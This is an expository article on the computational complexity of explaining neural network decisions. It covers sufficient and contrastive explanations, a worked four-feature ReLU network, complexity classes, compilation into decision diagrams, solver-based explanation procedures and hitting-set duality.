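# The computational complexity of explaining neural networks

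## Explaining a network's decision and measuring the cost

The computational complexity of explaining neural networks is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much computation it takes to give a correct reason for a trained network's output. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed operation to the result. Running the network on one input takes roughly as many steps as there are weights, so even a very large network produces an output quickly. Finding a reason for that output can take far longer, because the reason must also hold for other inputs. If a bank tells an applicant that her income and debts settled the refusal, it is claiming that every possible applicant with the same income and debts would also be refused, and each further item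 on the application form multiplies the number of such applicants.

An explanation of a model's decision can be false. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. Many widely used explanation methods rely on sampling and don't guarantee that this won't happen. Formal explainability, the subject of the survey, began with the stricter requirement that an explanation must hold for every input it covers.

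### Reasons in words and in symbols

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates three kinds of explanation with an imaginary journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. The editors might give a rejected author a sufficient reason, such as that the paper ran over ten pages in a font smaller than 11 point, which would rule it out whatever else it contained. They might give a contrastive explanation, which tells the author what to change, such as improving the motivation and deleting two formulas. Or they might give an explanation based on a count, such as that only one in twenty papers that don't cite the journal is accepted.

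To make these exact, take a classifier f with n features, each of which is 0 or 1, and an output that is also 0 or 1. A feature is one item of the input, such as whether the paper runs over ten pages. Choose a set S of features, hold them at the values they have in the input x, and leave the others open. Each way of filling in the open features is a completion, and there are 2^(n−|S|) of them, where |S| is the number of features in S. The set S is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if every completion gets the same decision as x:

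∀z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)

The set of all features passes this test trivially and explains nothing, so researchers look for sets that are small in one of two senses. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls these subset-minimal and cardinally minimal. Every smallest sufficient reason is minimal, but a minimal one can be larger than the smallest. Much of the literature calls a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation, and Marques-Silva describes it as an answer to the question "Why?".

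His "Why not?" question has a different answer. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set S of features whose values can change so that the decision changes, while the other features stay as they are:

∃z: f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x)

The two formulas are closely related. Changing the features in S can flip the decision exactly when the features outside S are not a sufficient reason for it, that is, when holding those features fixed does not guarantee the decision.

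All of these are local explanations, since they concern the decision on one input. A global explanation concerns a model's behaviour over all inputs. For example, Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a sufficient reason at every input.

### A network with four features

A small case makes the definitions easier to check. Let f(x) = 1 exactly when at least one of three conditions holds:

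- x1 and x2 are both 1;
- x2, x3 and x4 are all 1;
- x1 and x3 are 1 and x4 is 0.

The function comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, who give it as a truth table. The network below is not theirs but computes the same function. It has three hidden units that use the ReLU operation, relu(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers by zero:

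- h1 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = relu(x2 + x3 + x4 − 2)
- h3 = relu(x1 + x3 − x4 − 1)

The network outputs 1 when h1 + h2 + h3 is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit represents one of the three conditions and is 1 when that condition holds and 0 when it does not. The network outputs 1 for six of the 16 possible inputs: 0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111.

The input to explain is (0,0,1,1), or 0011 for short. All three hidden units are zero on this input, so the decision is 0. Fixing features 1 and 2 at 0 is enough to guarantee this decision, and so is fixing feature 2 at 0 and feature 4 at 1. Each pair allows four completions, two of which are shared, so there are six inputs to check. The table gives the value in each hidden unit before the ReLU.

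| Input | x1 + x2 − 1 | x2 + x3 + x4 − 2 | x1 + x3 − x4 − 1 | A completion of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | −1 | −2 | −1 | {1,2} |
| 0001 | −1 | −1 | −2 | {1,2} and {2,4} |
| 0010 | −1 | −1 | 0 | {1,2} |
| 0011 | −1 | 0 | −1 | {1,2} and {2,4} |
| 1001 | 0 | −1 | −1 | {2,4} |
| 1011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {2,4} |

No entry is positive, so every hidden unit is at zero on every row and the decision is always 0. Both {1,2} and {2,4} are therefore sufficient reasons. They are also minimal. Feature 1 alone is not sufficient, because 0111 keeps x1 at 0 but gets output 1. The same input rules out feature 4 alone, and 1010 rules out feature 2 alone. Checking single removals is enough because adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so no subset of an insufficient set is sufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva confirm that this decision has no other minimal sufficient reasons.

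Both pairs have two features, so on this input the minimal sufficient reasons are also the smallest. On the input 1111, where the decision is 1, {1,2} is again a minimal sufficient reason, but so is {2,3,4}, which has one more feature. No feature can be removed from {2,3,4} because the remaining two would no longer guarantee the decision. Without feature 2 the input could be 1011, without feature 3 it could be 0101, and without feature 4 it could be 0110, all of which get output 0.

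The contrastive explanations for 0011 are {2} and {1,4}. Changing x2 gives 0111, which has output 1. Changing x1 and x4 together gives 1010, which also has output 1, but changing either of them alone leaves the output at 0. Feature 3 appears in none of the four sets.

### Prime implicants and faulty circuits

These ideas predate machine learning. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, Quine (1952) wanted to find the simplest formula equivalent to a given one, which was useful because simpler formulas meant simpler electric circuits. He defined a prime implicant of a formula as a conjunction of conditions that guarantees the formula and contains no shorter conjunction that does. A minimal sufficient reason is a prime implicant that a particular input satisfies. For the four-feature network, {1,2} corresponds to the conjunction "x1 is 0 and x2 is 0", a prime implicant of the statement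 that the output is 0.

Quine also found that a minimal formula need not be the smallest. He gave a formula from which nothing could be removed, but which had simpler equivalents that deleting parts could not reach. He saw that the difficulty was the amount of work involved. One could already find the simplest equivalent mechanically by trying every simpler formula in turn, but he wanted a procedure "short enough to be practical".

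The link between the two kinds of explanation comes from work on diagnosing faults in systems. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) considered a system, such as a circuit, whose observed behaviour contradicts its description. A conflict set is a group of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, meaning the minimal sets that contain at least one component from every conflict set.

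Marques-Silva shows how to read an explanation problem this way. "Component i works" becomes "feature i keeps its value", and the observation becomes "the decision is different". Conflict sets become sufficient reasons, and diagnoses become contrastive explanations. In the worked example, the sets that share a feature with both {1,2} and {2,4} and contain no unnecessary features are {2} and {1,4}, the two contrastive explanations already found.

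### Five classes of question

With four features, anyone can answer all these questions by checking 16 inputs. With 100 features, ten of them held fixed, there are 2^90 completions, and a computer running the network a billion times a second would need about 39 billion years to try them all. Complexity theory sorts questions by whether some method avoids this kind of search, and questions about a network illustrate each of the main classes.

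P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Finding the network's output on 0011 is one such problem, since it takes one run of the network.

The question "Is there an input that gets output 1?" belongs to NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. For the four-feature network, the input 1010 is such a proof, because running the network on it once confirms that the output is 1. Finding a proof may be much harder than checking it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only a glance to check.

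In a coNP problem, every no answer has a short proof. For example, the answer to "Do all inputs with x1 = 0 get output 0?" is no, and the input 0111 proves it. The answer to "Do all inputs with x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 get output 0?" is yes, but the only evidence given so far is the full list of completions. Checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason always means answering a question of this form. So does a typical verification query, which checks whether any input in a given region gets a different decision.

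Searching for the smallest sufficient reason involves asking whether there is a set of at most k features such that all completions get the same decision. This question contains a choice followed by a check over all cases, and problems of that form make up the class Σ2p (read "sigma-two-p"). For 0011, the answer is yes when k is 2 and no when k is 1. Even a yes answer has no obvious quick proof, because confirming that a proposed set such as {2,4} works is itself a coNP question. Proving a no answer requires ruling out every set of the permitted size, and there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten features out of a hundred.

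Barceló and colleagues define Σ2p using an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step. Σ2p contains the problems an NP procedure could solve with such a subroutine. Here, the procedure guesses the set, then uses the oracle to check whether any completion is a counterexample. In this sense, finding an explanation can be harder than verifying a property, because the procedure must still choose the set even when the oracle does the verification.

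#P (read "sharp-P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP. "How many inputs get output 1?" has the answer six. The count can also start from a partly fixed input: with x2 held at 0, just one of the eight completions, 1010, gets output 1. If each of the other features is 0 or 1 with equal chance, feature 2 alone therefore keeps the decision on 0011 with probability 7/8. Counts of this kind underlie a looser sort of explanation. A δ-sufficient reason is a set of features which, held fixed, keeps the decision with probability at least δ, so {2} is a 7/8-sufficient reason although it is not a sufficient reason.

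### What a hardness result claims

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for one complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered that NP has complete problems. The standard one is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true.

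Networks have the same difficulty because they can compute formulas. Barceló and colleagues show how to build such a network, using relu(1 − x) for "not x" and relu(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) for "x1 and … and xn". The hidden units of the four-feature network follow the same pattern. Any formula can be turned into a network of similar size, and an input with output 1 is then an assignment that makes the formula true. Marques-Silva notes that deciding whether any input gets a given decision is NP-complete for neural networks.

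Nobody has proved that complete problems lack fast methods, so hardness theorems about explanations depend on unproven beliefs. One is that P is smaller than NP, a conjecture often regarded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Researchers also widely believe that Σ2p is harder than NP and #P harder still, though Barceló and colleagues caution that comparing Σ2p with #P needs some care, because Σ2p consists of yes-or-no questions and #P of counts.

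Complexity results also depend on how the size of the problem is measured. For networks, Barceló and colleagues measure size as the total number of bits in the weights and biases. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that explanations take only polynomial time to compute when the function is given as a truth table. This is compatible with the hardness results for networks, because the size of a truth table grows exponentially with the number of features. The four-feature network has 19 weights and biases, including zeros, and its truth table has 16 rows. A network with 40 features and three hidden units would have 127 weights and biases, and its table would have more than a trillion rows. Because NP-completeness describes how computation time grows with network size, it applies to a problem over all networks rather than to any single network.

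This growth is measured in the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P differs from NP, no algorithm is both correct and fast on every network, though one may still be fast on most networks, or on all those that people actually train. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, the worst case is often a more reliable measure of difficulty than the average case, which is informative only under fairly specific assumptions. It is not obvious what those assumptions should be for trained networks. Barceló and colleagues nevertheless list the worst-case view as one limitation of their analysis.

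Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that computationally hard problems are out of reach in practice. He points out that SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. This is strong evidence about the formulas engineers give to solvers, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks because their encodings may have a quite different structure. He also reports that the first experiments with formal explanations raised doubts about whether the approach was practical.

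## Compiling networks into easily queried circuits, from 2018

A SAT solver must start a new search for each question about a network. Knowledge compilation does the heavy computation once, translating the model into a form in which later questions can be answered quickly. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) proposed using it for explanations in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They observed that any classifier with discrete features defines a function from feature values to decisions, however it computes them. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations depend only on that function. One can therefore explain the model using a compiled circuit, which is a Boolean circuit or decision diagram that computes the same function and is easy to query.

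### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram is a branching graph that tests one feature at a time. It works like a decision tree, except that branches may merge, so several paths can share the same later tests. In an ordered diagram, every path tests the features in the same order, though it may skip some. In a free diagram, different paths may use different orders, as long as no path tests a feature twice.

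Testing x1, x2, x3 and x4 in that order gives an ordered diagram of the four-feature network. The diagram has seven decision nodes, labeled A to G in the table, with A as the root.

| Node | Feature tested | If it is 0 | If it is 1 | Ways to get output 1 from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | go to B | go to C | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| B | x2 | output 0 | go to D | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | x2 | go to E | output 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
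| D | x3 | output 0 | go to F | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| E | x3 | output 0 | go to G | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| F | x4 | output 0 | output 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| G | x4 | output 1 | output 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

One pass from the bottom row to the top counts the accepted inputs. Each entry in the last column is the number of ways to set the node's own feature and all later ones so that the output is 1. At node C, setting x2 to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the values of x3 and x4, which contributes four ways. The total at the root is 6, which is correct. The work grows with the number of nodes rather than the number of possible inputs.

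To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, a search follows only the matching edge at each fixed feature and both edges at the others. The set is sufficient if the search reaches only one output. For the input 0011 and the set {2,4}, x2 stays at 0 and x4 at 1. The search goes from A to B and C. B leads to output 0, and C leads to E, which leads to output 0 or to G. G leads to output 0 because x4 is 1. The search never reaches output 1, so {2,4} is sufficient. If x4 were not fixed, G would also lead to output 1, along a path that gives the counterexample 1010. The method is correct because no path tests a feature twice. A path that took x1 as 0 and later as 1 would not correspond to any input.

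Finding the smallest change that flips a decision is a shortest-path problem. Each edge has length 0 if it matches the input and 1 if it doesn't, and the shortest path to the opposite output gives the smallest change. For the input 0011, the path through A, B, D and F to output 1 has length 1 because only the edge for x2 differs from the input, which gives the contrastive explanation {2}. The path through A, C, E and G has length 2 and gives {1,4}.

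### Deterministic decomposable circuits

These methods also work on a broader class of structures, circuits of AND and OR gates in which only single features can be negated. A circuit is decomposable if the parts under an AND gate never share a feature, and deterministic if no two parts under an OR gate can be true at once. Any ordered or free diagram translates directly into a circuit with both properties. For instance, node C becomes "x2 is 1, or x2 is 0 and E holds".

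One counts accepted inputs by multiplying counts at each AND gate and adding them at each OR gate, doubling an alternative's count for every feature it leaves open. For node C, this gives 4 + 1 = 5. Counting also shows whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision, which is true if the circuit accepts all completions or none once those features are fixed. To find the smallest change that reverses a decision, one keeps a separate count for each number of changed features and finds the lowest number at which some input gets the other decision. Researchers later used the same structure to compute exact Shapley scores, which measure a feature's average effect on the expected output over all orders of fixing the features. But finding a smallest sufficient reason is still hard, even on a decision tree.

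Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) are more general than ordered diagrams and less general than deterministic decomposable circuits. They branch on whole formulas instead of single features and can be exponentially smaller than ordered diagrams. Shih and colleagues point out that, among the classes they list beyond ordered diagrams, only SDDs allow negation in linear time. A compiler needs negation both to combine parts and to explain negative decisions.

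### What compiled classifiers revealed

Shih and colleagues tested the idea on Bayesian network classifiers, which calculate the probability of a class from the observed features and output 1 when it reaches a threshold. In the simplest kind, naive Bayes, each feature raises or lowers the odds of the class by a fixed factor. The compiler tests one feature after another and merges nodes when the classifiers left after those tests would make the same decisions. For a naive Bayes classifier with n two-valued features, the resulting diagram has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, about a million for 40 features. For latent-tree classifiers, which place a tree of hidden variables between the class and the features, the bound is 2^(3n/4), about a billion for 40 features.

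The diagram for a real classifier can be much smaller than a table of all its inputs. One classifier predicted the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91% accuracy. It had 65,536 possible inputs, but its diagram had 630 nodes. On four datasets with 15 to 22 features, computing the minimal sufficient reasons for one decision from the finished diagram took on average about 0.02 seconds.

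The explanations were long. Every sufficient reason for any of this classifier's decisions contained at least nine votes. For example, the classifier correctly labelled as a Republican one congressman who had voted yes on seven of the 16 issues. That decision had 30 minimal sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. Three of his yes votes would have been enough if he had voted no on the other 13 issues, but it took nine votes to guarantee the same label however he voted on the other seven.

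### Compiling a network neuron by neuron

Darwiche's survey *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes how his group extended the method to neural networks. The extended method applies to networks with 0/1 inputs and step units, which output 1 when the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a unit makes the same kind of decision as a naive Bayes classifier, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so the earlier compiler can be adapted to neurons.

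The compiler first turns each neuron into a decision diagram. On 0/1 inputs, unit h3 of the four-feature network is 1 exactly when x1 + x3 − x4 is at least 2. A path ends in output 0 as soon as x1 or x3 is 0, because the sum can no longer reach 2. If both are 1, the output depends on x4, so the diagram has three nodes. Merging saves nodes in larger neurons, because paths with the same running sum after the same inputs can share the rest of the diagram. For example, if the condition is that at least two of x1, x2, x3 and x4 are 1, a path where only x1 is 1 can merge after x2 with a path where only x2 is 1.

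Small integer weights keep the number of different sums low. If the absolute values of n integer weights add up to W, there are at most W + 1 possible sums after each test, so the diagram has at most n(W + 1) nodes. A neuron with 50 inputs and weights between −10 and 10 therefore needs at most 25,050 nodes, although its inputs have about 10^15 possible combinations of values. Each extra decimal digit in the weights makes this bound about ten times larger. With the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, no two paths have the same sum, so merging paths with equal sums saves nothing.

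Replacing every neuron with its diagram gives a Boolean circuit for the whole network. The circuit is still compact, but it is generally neither deterministic nor decomposable, because neurons in the same layer share inputs. The compiler must therefore combine the neurons' diagrams into a single diagram or SDD over the network's inputs. In the worked example, the diagrams for h1, h2 and h3 have two, three and three nodes. Joining the first two with OR gives a five-node diagram, and adding h3 gives the seven-node diagram in the table.

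That case is unusually mild. Joining two ordered diagrams with a and b nodes can produce roughly a × b nodes, so sizes may multiply at every step. Size also depends on the order of the tests. For example, suppose a network has 40 inputs and 20 hidden units, each hidden unit checks whether both inputs in its own pair are 1, and the output is 1 if any hidden unit fires. Testing each pair together gives 40 decision nodes, while testing the first member of every pair before all the second members gives 2,097,150, because the diagram must record which first members were 1. Finding the best order for a given function is itself NP-hard.

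The survey reports that this technique compiled networks with hundreds of inputs. The number of inputs alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since a single neuron with hundreds of inputs and small weights is easy to compile. In a case study on handwritten digits, Darwiche's group found that two networks trained on the same data could both be highly accurate yet differ greatly in robustness, meaning how many pixels must flip before the decision changes. However, this robustness was averaged over all possible black-and-white images, most of which look like noise, so the difference may not hold for real digits.

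### Binarized networks and input regions

Other work focused on binarized neural networks, in which nearly all the weights and the hidden units' outputs are either −1 or 1. In 2019, Darwiche's group used a learning algorithm to compile these networks into decision diagrams. The algorithm builds a candidate diagram, and a SAT solver searches a chosen region of inputs for one on which the diagram and the network disagree. The algorithm uses any disagreement to correct the diagram. When the solver proves that none remains, the diagram matches the network exactly on that region.

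Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, described this approach as limited to toy networks, such as one with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, and instead built the diagrams directly from the network's structure. Because the weights are −1 or 1, each hidden neuron reduces to the condition that at least k of its n inputs have the right value, for which they construct a diagram with about k(n − k) nodes. A neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an image in a common digit dataset, needs at most about 154,000 nodes.

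Their tool handled networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. It counted exactly how many inputs a network got wrong, and was 5 to 1,340 times faster than an earlier method that used SAT solving to approximate the count. It also computed minimal sufficient reasons. But it could handle networks of this size partly because each diagram covers only a chosen region of inputs, such as all images within a few pixel changes of a given one. A sufficient reason from such a diagram guarantees the decision only inside that region, which is weaker than the definition requires.

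### Why the cost cannot vanish

Encoding a network as logic is easier than answering queries about it. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, also from 2018, showed how to turn a binarized network into an exact Boolean formula for a SAT solver, but the solver must still search for each answer. A compiled circuit can be queried quickly, so some of the difficulty must lie in building it.

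Shih and colleagues proved that compiling is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers. Their proof uses the NP-complete problem of splitting a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They construct a classifier with one feature per number. Each feature adds its number to a total if it is 1 and subtracts it if it is 0, and the classifier outputs 1 when the total is above zero. Flipping every feature reverses the sign of the total, so positive and negative totals are equally common. If no equal split exists, the total is never zero and exactly half the inputs get output 1. If a split exists, some totals are zero and fewer than half the inputs get output 1. For example, three of the eight inputs get output 1 for the numbers 3, 1 and 2, which split equally, compared with four for 3, 1 and 1, which don't.

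Counting inputs with a decision diagram takes one pass through it, so a compiler that was fast on all such classifiers would solve the splitting problem quickly, and P would equal NP. The argument works only for large numbers, because merging equal sums already solves the problem quickly for small ones. For the same reason, a single neuron is easier to compile when its weights are small.

Compilation doesn't remove the difficulty from a whole network. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, showed how to translate SAT formulas quickly into binarized networks as well, which makes counting the inputs that such a network accepts NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, then, no compiler can quickly turn every binarized network into a circuit on which counting is easy. For some networks, either every such circuit is enormous or a small one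 takes very long to find, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

### How far compilers have got

*A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses compiled circuits to find changes to an input that would alter a decision. It lists the compilation step as its main problem, along with scaling to many features.

Compilers have improved considerably since then, at least for Bayesian network classifiers. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, arrange the features in a tree and stop exploring a branch as soon as the features fixed so far determine the decision. Given up to four hours for each of 554 problems with 13 to 30 features, their compiler finished 492, while the previous one finished 166. For one classifier with 22 features, compilation time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30, and the circuit had 2,453 nodes for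 about 4.2 million possible inputs. Another classifier built from the same Bayesian network still took 1,936 seconds, so compilation time is hard to predict from the number of features.

General-purpose compilers, which take any logical formula as input, also fail on problems much smaller than large networks. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), the compiler d4 can produce deterministic decomposable circuits for 6×6 Sudoku, which is beyond any SDD compiler, but it fails on 9×9. The paper also points to a newer compilation target, the tensor train, which stores a function as a chain of small tables, one for each feature. Tensor trains support the same fast operations as ordered decision diagrams and can be strictly more compact. The NP-hardness argument applies to them too, because counting on a tensor train is fast.

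## Abductive and contrastive explanations, from 2019

Compiling a network makes later questions quick to answer, but the compiled circuit can be enormous, and someone who wants a single decision explained may never need it. The alternative is to leave the network as it is and send a solver only the questions needed to explain that decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva did this for small networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018, published at a conference in 2019). In logic, abduction is reasoning back from an observation to something that would account for it, which is why a minimal sufficient reason is called an "abductive explanation".

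### Encoding the network

Their best solver worked on mixed integer linear programs, which are sets of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit is not linear, so the encoding adds some helper variables. Unit h3 of the four-feature network becomes

x1 + x3 − x4 − 1 = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

Here y is the unit's output and s is the size of the negative part that the ReLU cuts off. On the input 0011 the left side is −1, so y should be 0 and s should be 1. The equation alone would also allow y = 4 and s = 5. To prevent this, the encoding adds a variable z, either 0 or 1, that forces y to be 0 when z is 1 and s to be 0 when z is 0. This leaves only the correct values.

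A verification query about the set {2,4} combines these constraints for all three units with x2 = 0, x4 = 1 and the condition that the output is 1. The solver either finds values for x1 and x3 that satisfy all the constraints, which gives a counterexample, or proves that no such values exist. Here none exist, so {2,4} is a sufficient reason. The whole-number variables make the problem difficult, since each z doubles the number of cases the solver may have to consider.

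### Dropping features one at a time

One query checks one set. To find a minimal sufficient reason, Ignatiev and colleagues used a simple deletion procedure:

1. Fix all features at their present values.
2. Release the next feature and run a verification query.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, fix the feature again and keep it. Otherwise leave it free from then on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form a minimal sufficient reason.

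On the input 0011, trying the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the following run.

| Feature released | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4} | none | drop 1 |
| 2 | {3,4} | 0111 | keep 2 |
| 3 | {2,4} | none | drop 3 |
| 4 | {2} | 1010 | keep 4 |

The result is {2,4}. In the reverse order, the procedure drops features 4 and 3, keeps 2 and 1, and returns {1,2}. It never needs to retest a feature it has kept, because no subset of an insufficient set is sufficient.

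The procedure makes one query per feature, but it doesn't always find a smallest sufficient reason. For the input 1111, querying the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {2,3,4}, although {1,2} is also sufficient.

### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks on 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features. Each network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. On a laptop, they tried to explain every sample in a dataset within 30 minutes, first with minimal sufficient reasons and then with smallest ones. The table gives the averages per decision for five of the datasets, with the faster of the two solver types they tested.

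| Dataset | Features | Size, minimal | Time, minimal | Size, smallest | Time, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 s | 4.86 | 0.41 s |
| Heart disease (Statlog) | 13 | 8.13 | 0.15 s | 7.09 | 1.01 s |
| Congressional votes | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
| Backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 s | not finished | not finished |

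Computing a minimal sufficient reason took less than a second on average on every dataset. These reasons contained about 60% of the features on average, and for some samples the procedure could not drop any. Smallest sufficient reasons were usually only slightly shorter, and the solver ran out of time looking for them on three of the 12 datasets.

The votes dataset included the Republican congressman whose shortest reasons under the compiled Bayesian classifier contained nine votes. The procedure found minimal reasons for him of three to five votes across four separately trained networks. The paper suggests that networks may generalize better. But the two methods explained different functions, so the comparison is about the classifiers and is not evidence that either method produces shorter explanations.

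Images were much harder. For networks that told two handwritten digits apart from 784 pixels, a minimal sufficient reason took an average of about 53 seconds to find, or roughly 0.07 seconds per query, and contained about 64% of the pixels on average. No search for a smallest reason finished within an hour. The reason found also depended on the order in which pixels were deleted. Starting at the top left corner removed the top of the image and kept the bottom, which was logically correct, but a viewer could learn little about the digit from it. Starting with the pixels far from the centre gave another, equally valid reason. These figures reflect the solvers of 2018, and tools built on dedicated verification engines have since handled larger networks.

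### Which explanations have short proofs

The same solver can find contrastive explanations. The procedure now starts with every feature free and tries to fix them one at a time, leaving a feature free only if fixing it would make the other decision impossible. For 0011 and the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it fixes feature 1, leaves feature 2 free, and fixes features 3 and 4, which gives the explanation {2}.

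Contrastive and abductive explanations need different evidence to convince someone who doesn't trust the solver. A single changed input, such as 1010, proves that changing features 1 and 4 can flip the decision on 0011. An abductive explanation claims that the fixed features are sufficient for the decision, which is a coNP question. If every true sufficiency claim had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. This difficulty arises even when no features are fixed and the claim is that the network never gives the other decision.

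For minimality, the situation is reversed. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) points out that one counterexample for each feature in a sufficient reason proves that the reason is minimal. For {2,4}, the inputs 0111 and 1010 do this. Proving that the contrastive explanation {1,4} is minimal means showing that changing feature 1 or feature 4 alone does not change the output, or equivalently that {2,3,4} and {1,2,3} are sufficient reasons.

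The difference also affects the number of queries. To find a smallest contrastive explanation, one can ask the solver whether changing at most k features is enough to flip the decision, and halve the range of possible values of k each time. With 784 pixels, this takes about ten queries. According to *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020), in the worst case every known method for finding a minimal sufficient reason needs a number of queries proportional to the number of features.

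### Hitting-set duality

The main result of the 2020 paper is that either kind of explanation determines the other. The minimal sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the same is true with the two kinds swapped.

The first half has a short proof:

1. Every sufficient reason S meets every contrastive explanation C. If they shared no feature, one could flip the decision by changing features in C while leaving S alone, so S would not be sufficient.
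2. Every set S that meets all the contrastive explanations is a sufficient reason. If it were not, some completion of S would get the other decision. All the features changed in that completion lie outside S. Restoring as many of them as possible without losing the flip leaves a contrastive explanation, and S does not meet it, which contradicts the assumption.
3. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the sets that meet every contrastive explanation, so the minimal sets of each kind are the same too.

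For the second half, changing features in a set C can flip the decision exactly when the features outside C are not a sufficient reason. This happens exactly when no minimal sufficient reason lies entirely outside C, which means that C contains at least one feature from each. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets with this property.

For 0011, the two contrastive explanations are {2} and {1,4}. A set that shares a feature with both must contain feature 2 and either 1 or 4, so the smallest such sets are {1,2} and {2,4}, which are the minimal sufficient reasons.

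Ignatiev and colleagues derived the theorem from Reiter's work on diagnosis, using contradictory formulas. For example, the false statement that the output on 0011 is 1 contradicts the four true statements "x1 is 0", "x2 is 0", "x3 is 1" and "x4 is 1" taken together. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of these true statements that contradicts the false one, but would no longer do so if any statement were removed from the set. One such subset is "x2 is 0" and "x4 is 1", which together rule out the output 1. A minimal correction subset is a minimal set of the true statements whose removal makes the rest consistent with the false one, such as "x2 is 0" alone. The first kind of subset corresponds to minimal sufficient reasons and the second to contrastive explanations. This was useful in practice because researchers had already written efficient programs for finding both kinds.

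Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had published a related theorem a year earlier, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. It concerns conditions that guarantee a decision and are not tied to a particular input. A condition that guarantees output 0 must conflict with every condition that guarantees output 1, since otherwise some input would satisfy both. In the four-feature network, "x1 is 0 and x2 is 0" conflicts with "x1 is 1 and x2 is 1".

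When there are more than two possible decisions, the 2020 duality covers changes that lead to any other decision, but not changes that must lead to a particular one, such as turning a 3 into an 8.

### Finding all explanations, or a smallest one

Duality lets a program search for both kinds of explanation at once. The program keeps a list of the contrastive explanations found so far. In each round, a separate solver finds a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each explanation on the list and does not contain any sufficient reason already found. A verification query then checks whether this set is sufficient. If it is, the set is a new minimal sufficient reason. If not, the query returns a counterexample, and the program shrinks the set of features changed in it to a new contrastive explanation. For 0011, a run could go as follows.

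| Round | Proposed set | Counterexample | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | 1111 | contrastive {2} |
| 2 | {2} | 1010 | contrastive {1,4} |
| 3 | {1,2} | none | sufficient {1,2} |
| 4 | {2,4} | none | sufficient {2,4} |
| 5 | no set left | | stop |

In round 1, the counterexample 1111 changes features 1 and 2. Restoring x1 gives 0111, which still gets output 1, so changing x2 alone is enough. In round 5, any set that shares a feature with each of the two contrastive explanations contains {1,2} or {2,4}, so the lists are complete.

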